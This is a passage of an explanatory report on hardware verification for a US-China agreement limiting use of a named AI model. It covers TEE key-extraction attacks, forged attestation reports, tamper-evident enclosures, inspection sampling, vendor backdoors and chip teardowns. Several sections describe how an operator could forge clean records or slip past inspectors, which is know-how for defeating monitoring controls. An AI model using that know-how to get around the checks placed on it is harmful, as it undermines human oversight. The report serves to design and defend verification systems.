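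Intel couldn't easily have fixed the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the part of existing CPUs that encrypts memory. They recommended software defenses, which The Hacker News expected to be expensive. DDRop came out 11 months later, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported that it has no simple software patch either. Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models.

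Vendors have fixed flaws in firmware. AMD released updates against Fabricked, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that was outside the threat model because it needed physical access. A verifier could require the operator to install such updates, since attestation reports include the firmware version. But researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it the following April. A state that had found the flaw independently could have used it throughout those eight months.

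### Why one extracted key matters so much

When someone extracts a key from an ordinary cloud server, the main victims are the customers who keep data on that server or trust its reports. They can move to a provider whose buildings they trust, and many did something similar after TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveyed blockchain networks that had depended on attestation and found that every network that published a response either already limited who could join or started doing so.

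Chuang and colleagues recommend the same approach. Users could check that a server is in a secure cloud data center, or accept only particular CPUs they know are in safe places. Neither check helps the treaty verifier, because a location check would only confirm that the server is in the operator's hall, where the operator can tamper with it.

Suppose the operator extracts the CPU's key from one server. The operator can then boot its own software on that server, load the named model, and sign a false report that the approved recording software is running. The server's eight accelerators are genuine and run approved firmware, so their reports pass. The operator can then sign a month of false workload records describing a translation service, and a verifier who checks every signature will find nothing wrong.

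If a registry ties each key to one server, an operator who has a server's key can forge reports only for that server. But that one server can hold a complete copy of the named model, so the verifier's claim about the whole hall can still be false.

A stolen key also casts doubt on older records. The verifier's nonces stop the operator from preparing records in advance, but by February the operator has all of January's nonces and could sign false versions of January's records. To prevent this, the verifier would have to collect each record, or at least its hash, within minutes. Even then, the verifier wouldn't know when the operator stole the key, so it couldn't tell which collected records were genuine.

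#### What revocation can repair

A manufacturer can revoke a key by declaring its certificate invalid, and the verifier then rejects everything the key signs. This works well when a researcher or an honest company reports a stolen key, but a state that has extracted a key from its own server will not report it. The verifier could instead reject every CPU of an affected generation, but if the hall used only that generation, none of its 1,250 servers could produce a valid report.

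Giving each CPU a new identity would be less disruptive. Intel has published Platform Ownership Endorsement, a system in which a data-center operator signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a factory reset changes the CPU's identity, so earlier endorsements no longer apply and forged reports under the old identity fail the check.

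A treaty would need inspectors to make the statement, since the verifier doubts the operator's word. They could examine a server's hardware, watch the reset, register the new identity and seal the server. A project called Proof of Cloud already uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular CPU. Somebody has to check each CPU separately, though, which would mean at least 1,250 checks for the hall.

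The reset would make previously stolen keys useless but would not fix the underlying flaw. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the post, so an operator that could open the server again unnoticed could soon extract the new key. At the time of the post, Intel had not released the tools for its endorsement system, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Accelerators are harder to repair in this way because NVIDIA burns their signing keys in at the factory. If an operator extracted a key, the verifier would probably have to stop accepting that accelerator's reports permanently.

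### Security chips, enclosures and cameras

One defense is to keep the keys in a hardware security module, a part of the chip that is reserved for security functions and therefore simpler to protect. Baker and colleagues interviewed hardware-security experts, who often recommended these modules. Leading AI chips don't have them. NVIDIA's accelerators use a processor that also handles other tasks.

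Dedicated circuitry has not been reliable either. One of the experts said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Security has improved on the iPhone, where people used to bypass secure boot routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. However, Apple could improve its design over many generations of phones, and most of the people trying to break it did not have a national laboratory.

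AMD plans to sell chips with a stronger physical defense. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the new Versal chips have a second layer of silicon across the back that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes the layer. AMD says this does not make the chips tamper-proof. It is aiming them at defense systems and data-center networking, among other uses, so a similar part might one day serve in a verifier's monitoring equipment, though the chips are not data-center accelerators. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027.

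#### Putting the hardware in a box

An enclosure can protect a larger part of the server. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show a trace after someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which disable the accelerator in response. Once the enclosure designed by Petrie and colleagues has erased its secret keys, the hardware can no longer sign anything, so it cannot answer the verifier's next challenge.

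A third option derives the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, a technique called a physically unclonable function. The device measures the irregularities each time it needs the key, so it never has to store the key and a thief has less to look for. Opening the enclosure changes the irregularities, which prevents the device from producing the same key again.

The size of the enclosure matters as much as its type. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, one accelerator board, several accelerators or a whole rack. TEE.fail and DDRop targeted the server's CPU and memory, so a box around each accelerator would not have stopped them. A box around each server would enclose both, and the hall would need 1,250 boxes instead of 10,000. However, every repair inside a server would require opening its box. If each server needed one repair a year, inspectors would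 have to attend three or four openings a day.

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several layers of protection. An inspector might put a numbered seal on the outside of a server, with a sensor underneath that erases the keys. The operator would then have to defeat both without leaving a trace.

#### Watching the room

Cameras can show whether anyone has opened a server between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras to monitor chips in untrusted surroundings. These cameras are much cheaper than new chips and work with any manufacturer's hardware. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install, so a camera that took one picture every half hour could miss the installation. An unexplained power cut to the cameras would be as troubling as a gap in the workload records.

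Cameras and seals cannot detect tampering that happened before inspectors installed them. The operator might have extracted keys or altered servers years earlier, when no agreement existed. Inspectors would therefore have to open and examine every server once before relying on seals.

Some alterations are too small to see from outside the chip. To find them, inspectors could take apart a few randomly chosen accelerators in a laboratory. Ansari mentions cutting chips into cross-sections as one way to find evidence of a state's tampering. A teardown destroys the accelerator, so inspectors can examine only a small sample. If the operator had altered six of the 10,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,930, at a cost of about $118 million, for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If it had altered 600, they would have to destroy only about 50.

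### Preventing tampering or finding it later

Petrie and colleagues want their enclosures to be tamper-proof even against states. Ansari argues that this standard is too high and that a treaty should aim for tamper-evident hardware, since nuclear safeguards also rely on detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, sends inspectors, uses surveillance equipment and takes environmental samples, so a state that diverts uranium runs a serious risk of discovery, even though the agency can't physically prevent it.

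In Ansari's version for AI chips, the hardware should make tampering cost companies and private groups more than obeying the rules. A state can afford almost any attack on a single chip, so in that case the hardware should ensure that the attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find later. Engineers are more likely to achieve this than to build a chip that no laboratory can open. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their design may have to compromise on security and that reaching a high standard could take several years.

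Scher and Thiergart describe tamper-proof chips as tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in, because the chip destroys its own capabilities when someone opens it. They rate the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimate that they would take one to five years. On this view, both kinds of chip need much of the same technology for detecting an intrusion and differ mainly in how they respond to it.

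The main objection to tamper-evidence is that finding a violation late does not undo it. Turning diverted uranium into a weapon takes time, so inspectors who discover the loss early may be able to raise the alarm before the weapon is built. The named model, however, is ready to use as soon as a server has loaded it. A government hacking team could finish a month of work with it before inspectors find the broken seal in the next quarter.

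Petrie and Aarne say tamper-evident enclosures suit cases where inspectors can reach the accelerators and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. The two states could arrange inspections, but whether they could tolerate a delay depends on why they object to the named model. If they fear the gradual effects of millions of people using it, evidence after three months would still let the other state respond before most of the harm was done. Three months might be far too long if they fear that one team could use the model to design a weapon.

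An enclosure that erases its keys but leaves the accelerator intact is probably the best compromise for this case. The verifier would learn of an intrusion at the next challenge instead of at the next inspection, and a false alarm would lead to a visit from inspectors without destroying a $30,000 chip. A state might still find a way to open the enclosure without triggering the erasure, so inspectors would have to look inside some of the enclosures.

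### How many servers to inspect

Suppose that inspectors choose servers at random and that an inspection always finds tampering if there is any. If the operator has altered 12 of the 1,250 servers, the first server they open has a 1,238 in 1,250 chance of being unaltered. If it is, the second has a 1,237 in 1,249 chance, and so on. After 275 inspections, the chance of having found nothing is:

(1,238 ÷ 1,250) × (1,237 ÷ 1,249) × … × (964 ÷ 976) ≈ 0.05

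So 275 inspections give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered server. The number rises steeply when there are fewer to find:

| Altered servers | Conversations they could handle at once | Inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Share of the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12,000 | 60 | 5 percent |
| 12 | 2,400 | 275 | 22 percent |
| 5 | 1,000 | 563 | 45 percent |
| 2 | 400 | 971 | 78 percent |
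| 1 | 200 | 1,188 | 95 percent |

If only one server has been altered, sampling is no better than searching the hall, because the chance of finding that server equals the share of servers the inspectors have opened.

If a team could open, examine and close one server a day, five teams would need 55 working days for 275 servers and about 238 for 1,188. The operator could use that time to restore an altered server before the inspectors reached it, or move the altered parts into a server that had already passed. The inspectors would have to choose each server without warning and seal it after the inspection.

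Regular inspections can strongly deter larger violations. Suppose inspectors open 30 randomly chosen servers every month. If 12 altered servers stay in use, the inspectors have about a 25 percent chance of finding at least one in any given month and a 97 percent chance over a year. If only one server is altered, they have about a 25 percent chance of finding it over a year and would take nearly 42 months on average, which is longer than an accelerator's usual service life of about three years. At the rate assumed earlier, that server could generate more than 500 billion tokens before they found it.

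Real inspections will miss some tampering. If each inspection had an 80 percent chance of detecting an altered server, the inspectors would need to open about 345 servers instead of 275 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If only one server were altered, opening all 1,250 would give them only an 80 percent chance of finding it.

Seals could make it practical to check every server. If looking at a seal took ten minutes, one inspector could check all 1,250 in 26 eight-hour days. The inspectors would then need to fully inspect only the servers with damaged seals, plus a random sample of the rest to test whether the operator had learned to open and replace seals without leaving a trace. A state could practice on spare seals just as it could on spare chips, so the inspectors might have to change the seal design from time to time.

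If inspectors opened the servers, the operator would worry that they might steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have faced the same suspicion for decades. The host state's representatives accompany them continuously, and a similar arrangement could work in a data center.

### Flaws that no update can fix

These inspections matter more when researchers find a flaw in the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues note that vendors can fix some firmware after a chip has left the factory, but usually not its circuits or firmware in read-only memory. One example is Starbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2020 in an older family of programmable chips. According to TechRadar, researchers said owners could fix it only by replacing the chips.

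Baker and colleagues estimate what this might cost for AI chips. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 10,000 accelerators in the example hall would cost $300 million, not counting labor or lost working time.

A flaw like the one behind TEE.fail would be cheaper to deal with, because the operator could replace its CPUs and keep its accelerators. But this would help only if the new CPUs didn't have the same weakness. Chuang and colleagues say that further research is needed to remove the weakness while still protecting such large amounts of memory, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

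Chipmakers would need years to add security features to accelerators. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions a research program with a four-year schedule to build a signing chip based on a physically unclonable function. New attacks can appear much faster, as the 11 months between TEE.fail and DDRop suggest. The two states should probably expect somebody to break at least one generation of chips while their agreement is in force.

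The agreement would therefore need rules for the period after a flaw is discovered and before all the affected servers are replaced. If the operator could replace 100 servers a month, the hall would take more than a year to finish, and the last servers would run with a publicly known flaw for all of that time. The verifier could ask the operator to switch off the affected servers, but at the start that would mean closing the whole hall. It could instead let them keep running, with more frequent seal checks and more reliance on network taps and memory tests. The operator would also have to replace the most exposed servers first, such as any with a broken seal or a gap in their camera footage.

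## Whose keys and whose chips a rival could trust

Seals, enclosures and inspections can show whether the operator has altered a server since inspectors first examined it, but not whether a chip left the factory with a copied key or a hidden flaw. For that, the verifier must trust the company that designed the chip (the vendor), the factory that made it, and any government that can give either of them orders.

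### What a dishonest vendor could do

The vendor decides which signed reports count as genuine. It certifies each chip's key, signs the firmware that secure boot will start, publishes the expected measurements and keeps the list of revoked keys.

A vendor that sided with the operator could help it cheat without anyone opening a server. If the factory generated the private keys on its own computers before burning them into the chips, it could keep copies, and the vendor could give the operator the copies for eight registered accelerators. A laptop could then sign clean reports in their names while the accelerators ran the named model. The factory can't copy the private keys if each chip generates its own and never releases it, but the verifier would still have to find out whether the chips work that way.

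An inspector could bypass the laptop by plugging a cable directly into the server. But the vendor could also have written start-up code that returns the approved measurements no matter what firmware it loads. Baker and colleagues point out that the firmware in secure boot attests to itself, so a malicious version might hide its own changes. They suggest taking some chips apart to read the memory that stores the earliest start-up code.

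A vendor could also defeat compute accounting by understating its chips' speed. If the accelerators in the example hall were 10 percent faster than published, the operator could account for all the computing the verifier knew about and still have the equivalent of 1,000 accelerators to spare. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with familiar ones to get an approximate figure. For a precise one, the verifier would have to examine the circuits to count the operations they perform per clock cycle, then measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

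### American and Chinese chips

How much of this matters depends on which government the vendor would help. The table assumes each government can make its own companies cooperate.

| Case | Verifier | Who could forge a clean report | Who could spy or sabotage through the chips | Likely refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips in China | United States | China, by attacking the hardware | United States, through the vendor | China refuses the chips or their monitoring features |
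| Chinese chips in China | United States | China, through the vendor | China only, against its own users | The United States refuses to rely on the reports |
| American chips in America | China | United States, through the vendor | United States only, against its own users | China refuses to rely on the reports |

With American chips in China, the verifier and the vendor are on the same side. NVIDIA would have no obvious reason to help China forge a report, though a thief or a dishonest employee might. China would worry that the United States could order NVIDIA to sign firmware that copies data or shuts the chips down. If NVIDIA had kept copies of the keys, the United States could also forge a report showing unapproved software on a Chinese server and accuse China of cheating.

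This case may become less important. US chipmakers have approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of NVIDIA's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An agreement that covered only American chips would leave out a growing share of China's computing.

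The main treaty proposals draw their technical detail from NVIDIA's hardware, so they leave open questions about Chinese chips in China, of which Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the obvious example. They don't establish whether an Ascend chip could sign an equivalent report, who holds its keys, or whether an owner can switch off secure boot. Even a full set of security features would not be enough for the United States, because Huawei would control the certificates and the Chinese government could give Huawei orders.

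China would face the same problem with American chips in America. The accelerators' certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and the CPUs' lead back to Intel or AMD. All three companies are American, so a Chinese verifier could check every signature in the hall and still have to trust its rival's companies.

A verifier has the most reason to accept reports from chips made by its own side, but an operator has good reason to fear those chips above any others. Buying from a third country would help only if both governments trusted it. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. China claims Taiwan as its territory and the United States sells it weapons, so neither rival is likely to see it as neutral.

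### The dispute over backdoors

According to TRT World, China's top cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA over whether location-tracking features could act as backdoors, giving the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA firmly denied it. Security specialists say in the same report that engineers can build location checks without compromising the chip or its users' secrets, but they are describing what is possible, and China would want to know what is inside the chips it has bought.

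Kahan (2026) later reported in *What Isn't Nvidia Telling?*, for the Israeli news site ynet, that an American member of Congress said NVIDIA representatives had privately admitted to him that the company could track its AI chips, contrary to its public position. Being able to track a chip doesn't prove that it has a backdoor. Still, if NVIDIA contradicted in private what it said in public, a rival government such as China's would have little reason to accept its denials.

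Petrie and Aarne's design goals for guarantee processors include avoiding two kinds of backdoor. One is a hidden means of surveillance or control, which would harm the operator. The other is a deliberate security flaw that lets insiders get around the checks, which would harm the verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state has to worry about both, because it is the operator at home and the verifier abroad.

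China also has grounds for concern even if it finds no hidden backdoor. NVIDIA is publicly known to have the authority to sign firmware, and a signed update could add a harmful function to a chip that had none when it was sold, so an honest denial today would not cover later updates.

### Publishing the design

One proposal is to use a root of trust with a public design. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Chinese and American engineers could check the same files for flaws or hidden functions.

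Reading the published design files would not show what the factory had built. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. The vendor could include the published circuit to answer the verifier's challenges while a second, secret circuit controls the accelerator. The verifier would therefore have to check how the root of trust connects to the rest of the chip, the part of the design that vendors least want to publish.

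Software has to be open to inspection too, and some of it is very long. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues suggest a much smaller operating system that does only what verification needs. They also note that some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program of that size meets its specification, though this takes a lot of work.

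Petrie and Aarne would give the guarantee processor its own block on the accelerator, so that the vendor could publish that block's design and keep the rest secret. Putting both on one chip also makes it harder to divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is added. The verifier would still need evidence that the secret part of the chip can't bypass the published part.

### Sharing control of measurements and updates

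If the verifier doesn't trust the vendor's list of expected measurements, the two states could produce their own. Baker and colleagues propose that they work together to load the agreed firmware on a protected computer, simulate the chip starting up, and release only the resulting hashes. The verifier could then rely on these measurements without seeing the operator's private code.

The protected computer must not depend on the vendor under suspicion. If NVIDIA's Confidential Computing protected the calculation, a Chinese verifier would be trusting NVIDIA again. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such technology is secure only on equipment that the verifier has other reasons to trust. The method also doesn't protect against dishonest start-up code, which could return the jointly produced hashes as easily as it could return the vendor's.

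Next, the states would have to deal with the vendor's power to sign updates, either by transferring it to somebody else or by revoking it. Both require a chip that can stop accepting the vendor's key. If the key is in permanent memory, no update can remove it. The chip should also have rollback protection, which rejects firmware with an older version number than the one stored in secure memory. Otherwise the operator could restart a server with firmware the vendor had signed years earlier. Several companies supply components with their own firmware for each accelerator, so the states might need to repeat the process for each supplier.

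Giving the key to the verifier would be worse for the operator, whose rival could then write the firmware for its chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor should accept an update only if enough named parties have approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, and an approved update could change the rules for later ones.

If the United States and China both had to sign firmware updates, neither could secretly add a harmful function, but either could block a repair. If researchers found a flaw that let anyone on the internet read the accelerators' memory, China could delay the update to keep spying on American servers, or because its engineers needed two months to study the code. The agreement could allow an emergency update with one signature, but then each side could install firmware the other hadn't approved. A safer rule would let the operator disconnect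 or switch off the affected servers until both sides had signed, although work would be lost.

### Taking chips apart

Engineers can check whether a factory built the published design by removing a chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate failures and patent disputes. In Baker and colleagues' outline, the verifier would compare the photographs with the layout that the vendor says it used, then work out the circuits from that layout and compare them with the claimed design. The verifier would still have to check the design itself for backdoors, because a factory could accurately build a design that contains one.

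Photographing a modern chip layer by layer is slow because it can have up to 100 layers. Engineers could work faster by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer. At $30,000 per accelerator, 100 copies would cost $3 million. Taking five photographs of every layer to reduce noise would raise the total to $15 million, excluding the cost of microscopes. If the verifier cared only about one part of the chip, such as the root of trust, it could photograph a much smaller area.

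Using many copies assumes that they are all the same, which is difficult to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical. Nor is there a known way to photograph tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip. Even after dozens of chips have passed, another one could contain a backdoor.

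Teardowns are much better at finding a flaw in the design than a flaw in a few selected chips. A design flaw appears in every copy, so the first chip the verifier examines will contain it, and the verifier only has to recognize it. But if the factory altered only six of the hall's 10,000 accelerators, the verifier would have to destroy about 3,930 for a 95 percent chance of finding one, just as it would if the operator had tampered with six.

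The vendor's government would probably object as well. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to any joint checking that reveals how leading companies design and make their chips, since those secrets have commercial and military value. Baker and colleagues reply that spies have reportedly already stolen much of this information, so disclosing it might do less harm than it seems. This argument is unlikely to persuade a company whose newest design is still secret.

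The two states could avoid some of these problems by watching the chips being made. Harack and colleagues think this could allow verification features in the fastest chips, if somebody invented a way to observe a factory without learning its secrets. Nobody has yet invented one for advanced chips.

### Small devices that both sides build

Alternatively, the two states could leave the accelerator untrusted and build separate monitoring equipment, such as a network tap or a power sensor. Baker and colleagues recommend that both states use one simple, open design, which they might develop together. The states would then divide the checks according to what each could lose.

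The verifier needs accurate readings. It could have a manufacturer it trusts make the devices, put them in tamper-evident cases and regularly inspect a random sample. The operator needs to know that the devices do nothing else. It could watch the manufacture and assembly, scan every device, take some apart, and limit how much data leaves each one. It could also keep them off the internet, so that the verifier couldn't send a sabotage command to all of them at once.

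These checks are more realistic for a simple device than for an accelerator. Harack and colleagues note that engineers can reliably photograph single-layer chips with much larger features than today's chips have. Such chips are slower, but a power sensor doesn't need the latest manufacturing process.

Analyzing the readings takes more computing power. To rerun a declared job with a permitted model, the verifier needs accelerators, which again raises the problem of whose chips both sides can trust. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, so it can trust their results. The operator controls the room around them and can block radio signals, inspect every cable, and search people for data as they leave.

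This arrangement would let each state use its own chips. The United States could bring NVIDIA accelerators to a guarded room in China, and China could bring Huawei accelerators to one in the United States. The operator wouldn't have to trust the visitor's chips, because nothing could leave the room without the operator's permission. But the comparison would have to allow for rounding differences between chips, and the operator would have to adapt its models to run on foreign hardware.

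Harack and colleagues combine simple devices in ordinary data centers with one data center that both sides have verified. They consider rules on data-center computing unverifiable today, but think they could become verifiable within about five years of serious effort. The experts the UN board consulted gave estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

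### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

Arms control offers a precedent for rivals agreeing to trust measuring equipment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which was banned, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking stage. The United States needed to know which missile was leaving the factory, but the Soviet Union didn't want inspectors to learn how the permitted one worked.

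The two sides agreed that American inspectors could stay at the factory gate and use an X-ray scanner to examine missiles inside their canisters. According to Harack and colleagues, this equipment let the United States confirm that missiles leaving the factory complied with the treaty. Work on the verification technology had started years before the two sides signed. Earlier nuclear agreements had relied on what each state could observe for itself, such as by satellite.

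The scanner's task was easier than that of a device in the example hall. It had to distinguish two kinds of missile by their dimensions as they passed through a gate, while the device would have to monitor a server continuously and distinguish models that may look alike from outside. The scanner also provided no information about missiles made elsewhere. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

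### Trusted readings or detailed ones

Baker and colleagues argue that separate devices are easier to trust because engineers can design them for security alone. An accelerator has to be fast and reach the market before its competitors, and extra security may slow the chip or delay its release. If someone finds a flaw in a separate device, the states can replace it and keep the accelerator.

But a separate device has access to less information. The UN board points out that power meters and bandwidth monitors added to existing hardware cannot attest to what happens inside the computation. Baker and colleagues agree that features built into the chip could eventually have the smallest margins of error. A tap that could read the weights would have to sit between the accelerator and its memory, but manufacturers build the two into a single package. A network tap is much easier to install but would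 capture only the named model's text.

For two rivals, trust probably matters more than detail at first. A signed record that identifies the exact model is of little use to a government that thinks its rival wrote the firmware, but both governments could accept a rough power reading. Taps and trusted clusters can recover some of the missing detail by rerunning a sample of the work. Both governments would have to accept that a single server in private use might go undetected.

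The two countries wouldn't have to use the same mix of evidence everywhere. Where China uses American chips, the United States could treat the chips' own reports as extra evidence if China allowed it. Where each country uses its own chips, the verifier would have to rely mainly on its own separate devices. China might call that unfair because the United States would get better evidence about the American chips in China, so an agreement might set a common minimum based on the separate devices.

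### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced talks on AI safety but no agreement on verification hardware. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before their next meeting in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is the closest the announced agenda came to verification, but sharing test methods doesn't let either side check what the other is running.

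After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

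Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that arms control for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Research on the equipment could start without a treaty, as it did before the INF agreement. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects with willing companies and paying outside experts to try to break the designs. American and Chinese engineers could each publish a design for a simple power sensor or network tap and invite the other side to attack it, without either government giving up a key or opening a data center.
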